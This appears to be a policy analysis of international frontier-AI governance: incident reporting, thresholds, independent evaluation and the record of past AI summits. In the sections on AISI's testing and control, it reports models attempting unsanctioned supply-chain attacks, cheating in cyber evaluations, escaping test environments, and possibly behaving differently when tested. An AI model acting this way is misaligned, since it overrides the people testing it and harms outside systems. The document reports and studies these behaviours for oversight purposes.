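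Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI saw "a shift in the risk landscape", in which harm could now come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people misusing public models. AISI also said that active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner, and that it would look to introduce such monitoring. The episode gave the institute first-hand experience of the danger and showed that even specialist testers could fail to contain a model. It also supports the case for rules that apply before release, since neither OpenAI's agents nor AISI's were serving customers at the time.

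### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The incident that affected the government most directly was a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. The attack led the government to take some services offline in the week before the Liaison Committee hearing.

Burnham told MPs that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", ABC News reported. On the same day, the Prime Minister's Office said more cautiously that investigations were continuing and that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI. The public evidence was therefore an inference. AI agents can work very quickly, but so can older automated tools. The authorities had also not yet identified the attackers, which made it hard to know what software they had used. At the end of November, AI's involvement was plausible, perhaps likely, but not established.

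The wider rise in reported AI-assisted attacks makes it more plausible. According to Woollacott, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of the increase may reflect greater alertness to AI.

Even with firm proof, the DWP attack would be poor evidence for the danger in AISI's letter. It would show people using AI as a weapon, whereas the letter is mainly about the risk that people might lose control of AI. Better-defended government computers would help against attacks but do little to prevent that loss of control. Burnham used the attack to explain why Britain had to step up protection at home, which is a fair use of it. The attack probably also made AI seem more urgent to MPs and voters who had never heard of recursive self-improvement.

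### Amodei's speed limit

When Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, he asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace, and what governments should do. His office published the questions without the answers, but both men had already supported slowing down. Parekh reports that Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman both endorsed Amodei's September plan within hours.

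Two days after the call, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would begin voluntarily with 14 days, during which it could still use the new model for safety and security work. Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest.

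The compulsory 90-day wait is meant to limit how fast the feedback loop can run. In the earlier example, the gap between models kept shrinking. If each model depends on help from the one before, the wait keeps that gap from falling below 90 days.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic's version is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half, which might give governments time to respond. Häggström would rather stop altogether. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful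 AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

The gap between 14 days and 90 also reflects the competition that the employees described in July. Parekh notes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits three months while its rivals do not could lose its lead. Amodei therefore wants democratic governments to coordinate the pace among their companies, and then to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. He singles out China, which would also have to consent to a G20-wide Compact.

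## What would common standards on transparency and access require of AI developers?

Amodei's waiting period would work only if someone outside a company could find out when it had started using a new model, and the four guardrails also depend on outsiders being able to see what companies are doing. The AI Security Institute began its work on standards cautiously. Three weeks after the UN speech, it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, but wanted to work out good practice with them that "could later inform formal technical standards".

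### From guardrails to duties

As of 6 December 2026, the British wording did not specify who must do what, by when and for which models, or who would see the result.

Under the human-control guardrail, AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when a model is going wrong and step in. The second requirement is easier to turn into a duty, because nobody can inspect the first directly. A standard could require developers to record what AI agents do on company systems, review those records as the work proceeds, and keep a tested way of stopping an agent. An evaluator could then plant 200 forbidden actions among ordinary ones, count how many the company's monitor catches, and time how long staff take to intervene. The AI Security Institute's Control Red Team already does related work, attacking frontier companies' internal monitors to find their weaknesses.

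Transparency standards would need to require developers to publish what they tested and found for each new model, and to report incidents urgently. On incident reporting, Britain has said only that developers should be "quick". A standard would also have to list the reportable events, set a deadline in hours or days, and name the authority that receives the reports.

The fullest proposal for independent checks is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would work inside the company continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and have a set route for raising the alarm. They would start with how the company monitors its own agents, what it permits those agents to do,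 and whether its models behave as intended. The chief executives of some frontier companies have already committed to hosting such assessments, so the debate may shift from whether to admit evaluators to what they are allowed to publish.

Public benefit is the hardest guardrail to turn into a standard, because no auditor can certify that a model is a force for good. A narrower duty might work, such as requiring developers that find a dangerous ability in a model to restrict the model to vetted users until its safeguards pass an outside test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) recounts that Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in April, when it withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking skills. G20 members would still have to agree on which abilities are dangerous.

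Any of these duties would go well beyond what the members accepted at Chapel Hill. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described something close to the opposite of an independent check when he said, after a talk with Lutnick, that every company had to "take it upon themselves to develop the technology safely", according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

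### The laws that already exist

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of the existing laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. Developers of these models must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

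A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers two days to make a first report of an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also calls for independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the code's safety chapter might indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

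The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts following it as adequate evidence of compliance with the AI Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. ITPro reported that Google and OpenAI agreed to the code, while Meta refused, saying it went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". A company that refuses the code must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* puts the start of enforcement in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones, so there is little evidence of how these powers work in practice.

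California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Their report on each new model must summarise the risk assessments and describe any third party's part in them (Goodwin, 2025). But the law does not require third-party assessment, so a developer could comply by reporting that no outsider had examined the model.

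SB 53 requires disclosures and also forbids developers from lying about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Without that ban, the required reports could be little more reliable than marketing.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. But it requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also differs in giving the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out, so New York can adjust its requirements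 without passing another statute.

### Voluntary reporting and testing

In 2023 the G7, a smaller group of wealthy democracies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the code's reporting framework. Companies that take part answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare companies, but the framework gives nobody a right to check an answer against the company's records.

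The OECD has separately devised a common format for describing AI incidents. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, calls it a step towards incident reports that can be used across borders. The G20 could include the format in a standard with little argument, since it doesn't require anyone to file a report.

AISI's agreements with developers give it access to the models themselves, which the OECD framework does not provide. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But the paper stresses that AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share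 anything. Anthropic later refused to let AISI examine a newer model before release, which shows how quickly such access can end.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to a network of testing bodies from ten governments. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it completed its first guide to good practice in evaluation. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eight of them have their own seats in the G20. China, India and Brazil are not in the network, so a G20 standard that relied on it would require those governments to trust tests they had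 no part in designing.

| | Threshold | Disclosure | Incident deadline | Outside testing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code** | 10²⁵ training operations | Safety framework and model report to the Commission's AI Office; public summaries where needed | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Expected under the code, with exceptions; the Commission can demand access | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
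| **California SB 53** | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Public framework and model reports; confidential summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No duty to allow it; large developers must describe any that took place | $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act (from January 2027)** | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Similar to California, plus details of ownership | 72 hours | No duty to allow it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
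| **OECD Hiroshima framework** | None; companies volunteer | Published answers to a questionnaire | None | Companies describe their own practice | None |
| **AISI agreements** | Models that companies agree to share | AISI publishes some of its findings | No public deadline | Yes, while the company consents | None |
| **International network** | None | Guides and joint exercises | None | Members test under their own arrangements | None |

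### When a model escapes during a test

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a large American developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. The model's training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and the company plans to sell it in the United States and Europe. The model finds a flaw in the test environment, reaches the internet and steals passwords from another firm's server. Staff notice that afternoon and shut the model down, and nobody is hurt.

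The case resembles real incidents. Besides those at OpenAI and AISI, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes one that Meta disclosed on 6 August 2026. The security firm Irregular had misconfigured a test, and a Meta model reached the internet and exploited a flaw in an outside service.

The developer would probably not have to report the event to California. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists another kind of incident that seems more likely to apply, in which a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. But the statute limits this to models that deceive the developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it excludes behaviour that a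 test was designed to provoke. A model that escaped through a software flaw may not have deceived anyone. If the company's lawyers decided that the event counted, the report would be due at the state's Office of Emergency Services by 16 March.

New York's definitions closely follow California's, so the same doubt would arise there. If the event counted, the deadline would be 4 March. New York allows one-fifth as much time as California, but this makes no difference if the event falls outside the definition.

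In the EU, a developer that had signed the code would probably have to report the theft to the AI Office by 6 March as a serious cybersecurity breach, because the code's incident duties cover a model's whole life, including before its release. But the law firm Latham & Watkins found that the code left the criteria for reporting serious incidents unsettled, and the developer might argue that a few stolen passwords were not serious. If it had built the model purely for its own use, it could also argue that the Act did not apply, because the Act's duties apply to models on the European market.

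Britain would have no specific right to be told about the escape. After the Hugging Face break-in, a parliamentarian asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether they were adequate. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of mandatory reporting among ten gaps in Britain's rules. The 24-hour reporting rule in the government's cyber-security bill covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. It might apply if the robbed firm was one of those, but the firm itself would then make the report, and it might not know that an AI model was responsible.

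Under the OECD framework, the developer could choose whether to mention the escape the next time it answered the questionnaire. The escape could therefore be reported only in Brussels.

A G20 standard would change this mainly by requiring developers to report the escape even if it hurt no one. Aviation authorities similarly collect reports of near misses, because a fault that nearly caused a crash may later cause one. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends a compulsory system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but only after deployment, so it would miss the March escape, which happened before deployment.

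A reporting requirement that is too broad would overwhelm the authorities. The AI Security Institute found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a rule that required developers to report each instance could generate thousands of reports. A workable standard might require developers to report within 72 hours when a model reaches a real system outside the test, and to periodically report the number of violations that stay inside it.

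The report could be short. California and New York already ask for the same four things, according to Counsel Stack and IRMI: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Governments would also want to know which outside systems the model interacted with and whether it had copied itself. They could ask what the developer had changed before resuming. After its own incident, the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

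Developers will object to sending 20 versions of one report to 20 governments. New York's law partly addresses this problem by allowing the state to approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. G20 members could similarly accept a report filed with the developer's home authority, provided that the authority passed it on. Some jurisdictions would need new laws to do this. California's SB 53, for example, lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

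### Which models should the rules cover?

Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an auditor can check it against the company's records. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, well below the American threshold, and would fall below the European one in just over two years. The rules would then no longer cover the model, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

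Training is also only part of the computing that affects what a model can do. The AI Security Institute found that giving an agent more computing power during a task changes how capable it appears and how fast frontier AI seems to be advancing. Two models on the same side of a training-compute threshold can therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a user with a large budget.

New York has moved partly away from computing power as a threshold. Its amendments replaced a computing-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The National Law Review gives the revenue threshold as $500 million. Better algorithms do not make a revenue test less effective, but the test gives lighter treatment to a start-up with rich investors and few customers, which could still train a very capable model.

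The companies' own safety policies mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could automate AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve developers with published policies of this kind, which companies began promising at the 2024 Seoul summit. Governments care about capability, so this is the best test in principle. But someone has to test the model first, and a developer that tests half-heartedly will find fewer capabilities.

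The options work better together. Computing power or revenue could determine which developers must test their models, and the test results could determine which models face the stricter duties. Governments would also need to review the thresholds about once a year. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a new Act, but 21 members would have to agree to each change to a figure in a G20 declaration.

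### Trade secrets and national security

Evaluators who can see how a company trains its models have access to information that would be valuable to its rivals. A detailed account of how a model broke into a server could help an attacker do the same. These are good reasons for secrecy, but a company could also use them as an excuse to hide something embarrassing.

Existing laws give some readers more information than others. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law and creates a confidential channel for developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. It also lets developers black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages in what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. These redaction rules would be a useful addition to a G20 standard, given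 the dispute over Anthropic's redactions. The standard could go further and let the evaluator state publicly whether a redaction hides anything that affects the conclusions.

Embedded evaluators may be more compatible with secrecy than outside testers, because they can read sensitive material on the company's premises under its security controls. They do not have to share everything they learn with people outside the company.

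Security is harder to manage between governments because the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and none of them will want to give the others technical details of a powerful hacking model. A standard could require that every member be told when an incident happened and how serious it was, while only governments that trust each other share the details. Britain and Canada, for example, agreed in October to share information on frontier risks and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Members outside these partnerships, however, would be agreeing to rules whose results they could only partly see.

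### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot then withdraw the model, monitor its use or fix copies on other people's computers. If the model attacked a hospital, the developer might learn about it from news reports. Most of the duties above, however, depend on the developer still controlling its model.

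In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute found that leading open models had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had found a gap of six to ten months. A rule that covered only closed models would restrain a given capability for about half a year, until open models matched it.

The obvious remedy is to check models before release. Since users can remove an open model's safeguards, evaluators would need to test whether it is acceptable without them. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and reported in October that the filtering worked and was selective, but that further training might undo it. Filtering would therefore delay misuse without ruling it out.

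Governments could also arrange early access to closed models for hospitals and banks, giving them four to seven months to prepare before open models catch up. Burnham's September aim of "preparedness" may be the most realistic one for open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

### Models that stay inside the company

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how, before a company releases a model, staff may misuse it, outsiders may steal it, or it may take harmful actions on its own. A company that uses its best model to build the next one might not release it for months, or at all.

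SB 53 partly covers this. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Three months is a long time if models are improving as quickly as AISI reports, and the summary contains only what the company chose to assess.

An internal audit team would be faster. It works for the company but separately from the people who build the models, and it can report problems directly to the board. But the board still decides what to do, and outsiders have to trust what the board says. GovAI's embedded evaluators are a stronger check because they don't work for the developer and they publish their findings.

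Either way, a standard needs a starting point other than the release date. It could require a developer to notify the authorities before it first lets a new model change the company's own code or run experiments without approval for each one. Both events leave records. A waiting period like Amodei's would begin at roughly the same point, so one notification could serve both rules.

### Control without proof

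The remaining difficulty affects the first guardrail most, because no test can prove that people will be able to control a model. The letter from AISI's directors concerned more powerful systems, but control problems have already appeared in current ones. When AISI's testing went wrong in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, trying to corrupt software that other people rely on. In later AISI simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

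Part of the problem is that a small number of tests cannot rule out rare failures. If an evaluator runs 300 independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company whose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day would have about 1,000 failures daily. Reducing the upper limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use, which is doubtful for a model that often suspects it is being tested.

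Monitoring models as they work avoids that assumption but has its own limits. The AI Security Institute's introduction to the subject, *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2 December 2026), warns that many monitoring methods are new and poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. If a rule required today's best method, companies could still be complying with the rule after the method had stopped working.

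One proposal, borrowed from industries such as nuclear power, is for the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and for an independent expert to try to find flaws in it. AISI has worked on safety cases since 2024. For an AI agent with access to company code, the argument might be that a monitor catches 95% of planted violations, that staff can stop the agent within two minutes, and that it cannot do irreversible damage in that time. The expert can test each claim. If the monitor caught only 80% with the next model, the safety case would no longer hold, and the developer would have to limit the agent's access or improve the monitor.

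This falls short of Burnham's guardrail, since a model could satisfy the safety case without doing "what we want" in any deeper sense, but it would give inspectors something to measure. A G20 standard could require the safety case and the outside challenge while leaving the methods to technical bodies that can update them more often than leaders meet.

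## What did earlier AI summits agree, and was it kept?

Governments and companies have promised some of these things before. Their commitments at four international AI summits between 2023 and 2026 included allowing outside testing, publishing safety policies and working out what counts as a severe risk. None of the summits produced binding rules. Britain started the series and signed the main text at three of the four, so the record also shows how it has treated the kind of agreement it now wants others to sign.

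### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government convened the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined the declaration almost a year later. Sixteen of the G20's 21 members took part, all except Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and the African Union.

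The participants accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not, and referred to "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Burnham's first guardrail is based on much the same concern. The United States and China had therefore acknowledged that concern in writing three years before he raised it, although the United States has since changed president.

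The governments were far more cautious about what anyone should do. They "encouraged" developers to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities, but only as far as was appropriate in context. They agreed to develop risk-based policies, while recognising that national approaches might differ. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in a fairly short text. The only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024, which they did in May.

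A vague promise to support shared research achieved more than its wording suggested, leading to a series of international scientific reports on AI risk. At Seoul, governments resolved to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The series was still running in February 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out with AISI as its secretariat. The project probably survived largely because it had a chair and a staff and did not require any government to change its behaviour.

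The main promise companies made at Bletchley was to open their models to testing before release. Four leading developers agreed to this, but by late April 2024, nearly six months later, three of them had not given AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied that the new agreements at Seoul "speak for themselves".

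Access did improve. AISI went on to test many models before release, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had evaluation agreements with five developers by May 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). But Anthropic could still refuse AISI access to its newest model this year. Companies kept their promise late and can withdraw it at any time, which makes it a poor foundation for the third guardrail, independent checks.

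### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main text, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. China signed neither that text nor the ministerial statement that 27 countries and the EU signed the next day.

In that statement, ministers said they would develop shared thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities posed "severe risks", and would try to have proposals ready for the next summit, in early 2025. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* gives as examples a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that can evade human oversight.

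This was more precise than anything governments had agreed at Bletchley, because it specified what they would produce and by when. They did not deliver it, as the Paris statement set no thresholds, and European and American lawmakers later used different tests for which models their rules cover.

### Who kept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments?

The companies' promise at Seoul is the easiest of the summit promises to check. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists signatories from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, among them China's Zhipu AI, which signed even though its government joined neither Seoul text.

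AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, divides the pledge into three outcomes. Broadly, companies were to manage severe risks, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and let outsiders see how. They also promised to define what level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They were to publish a safety framework explaining all this before the Paris summit. Four more companies signed later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows the last additions to the official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

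The best count comes from METR, which found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a frontier safety policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index that keeps track of the documents, covers the rest as they stood in December 2025:

- **Partial:** IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
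- **Nothing published:** 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

About ten months after the deadline, 60% of the signatories had done what they promised. Compliance was better among the developers with the most capable models, since the 12 that complied include nearly all the leading American companies. But the commitment's reach was limited. None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, had published a framework. Neither had Mistral, the best-known French developer, although France hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due. The count also leaves out companies that never signed, such as China's DeepSeek.

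Publishing a framework is also much easier than following one. METR warns readers not to treat inclusion in its index as an endorsement. Some policies published around the deadline seemed to let the company depart from them if its rivals took greater risks or its own commercial interests required it. The boldest promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous, is almost impossible for outsiders to check, because the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it.

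Even so, the Seoul pledge is the summits' best result with companies. It worked as well as it did because each signatory had to produce a document by a known date, and anyone could check whether it had. California's law and the EU's code of practice later took up the idea. It is hard to say how much the pledge contributed to them, but companies that had already written a framework had less reason to oppose a law requiring one.

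Companies have continued to make voluntary promises. By 30 September 2026, six had signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" after a meeting with King Charles, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Both agreements are too new for anyone to have tallied which companies keep them.

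### Paris, February 2025: why did Britain refuse to sign?

At Bletchley, governments had looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits". France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to promote itself as a place to build AI. It announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS.

CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

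US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and warned other countries against AI deals with authoritarian governments. The German broadcaster DW quotes him as saying that such partnerships meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

Britain's explanation was narrower. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), a Press Association report, Downing Street said the statement did not offer enough "practical clarity" on global governance or sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. A spokesman for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, denied that Britain was following Washington, saying, "This isn’t about the US."

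Ministers never added much to this. Lord Vallance repeated both reasons in a written answer two weeks later (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When a peer asked about it in July, Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote to him with almost the same sentence. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the statement and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

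This may not have been the government's real reason for refusing to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, read the refusal as a move to align Britain with the United States.

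The concern about security was at least consistent with the government's decision later that week to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The complaint about practical clarity is less convincing, because Britain had written the Bletchley Declaration, which was hardly clearer about who would govern what. A year after Paris, Britain and the United States both endorsed a still vaguer text in New Delhi. Britain therefore made the same choice as the United States both times, which fits the suspicion that Downing Street denied, though two cases are too few to prove it.

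The episode could cause trouble for the Manchester Compact. As of 6 December 2026, the four guardrails do not offer much practical clarity on global governance either, so a government that wants to decline them could repeat Britain's own objection. Britain's obvious reply would be to point to the standards that AISI has promised to publish.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The text from India's AI Impact Summit has the most supporters. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the number as 88 countries and organisations when the meeting closed. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since reached 92: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes 17 of the G20's 21 members, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, compared with 16 at Bletchley.

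The text they endorsed would be very hard to break. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In several passages the endorsers "take note" of a charter, network or playbook, which in diplomatic language means only that they acknowledge it exists. The section on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and the importance of secure systems, but assigns no tasks.

The subjects had also changed. The Bletchley text uses the word "safety" about a dozen times, while the New Delhi text never uses "safety" or "risk". Most of its passages concern skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and cheaper access to AI. Investment again featured heavily, with India securing infrastructure commitments of more than $250 billion, according to Oneindia's *New Delhi Declaration On AI Adopted* (2026).

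The emphasis changed partly because many of the governments that joined after Bletchley have no frontier developer to supervise, and they worry more about being unable to afford AI than about losing control of it. Some experts also preferred the new emphasis. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the Paris statement's shift away from AI safety, though they were disappointed with the summit as a whole. But the summits had begun by addressing catastrophic harm, and little more than two years later governments produced a text that did not mention it.

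The New Delhi summit took place before the Hugging Face break-in and the autumn's warnings, so it may be a poor guide to what governments would say now. There were signs of a change by June. Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents at their Évian summit, although their texts did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima reporting framework.

### The UN panel and the global dialogue

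United Nations members also agreed in 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue between governments, both more permanent than the summits. Both produced their first results in the summer of 2026.

The panel has 40 experts from every region, who serve in a personal capacity, and it released its first findings on 1 July. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers subjects from farming to child safety. Its findings on control resemble AISI's. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. According to a United Nations (2026) press release, the panel also warned, as AISI's directors later did, that governments which wait for conclusive evidence may miss their chance to respond.

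The agreement between the scientific reports is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the series that began at Bletchley, also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The co-chairs chose not to recommend any policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. That makes the panel's report easier for rival governments to accept, but it leaves others to do all the bargaining over policy. A full report is due in 2027.

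The UN's global dialogue on AI governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came. The United States took part only at working level, through an adviser from the White House science office. China was keener, and its ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be "the main channel" for governing AI, according to 闫 (2026) in *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*.

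Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions, which showed a split that matters to Britain. Governments ranked capacity-building (help with infrastructure, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' preference is understandable, since by the panel's figures the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also describes advanced chips and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in those two countries.

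The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging agreement they saw: AI holds promise if countries weigh the risks and build their own capacity; deep divides persist in computing power and skills; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and nobody can govern AI alone. None of these concerns the control of frontier models or the reporting of incidents, although the agenda had included safety and human oversight.

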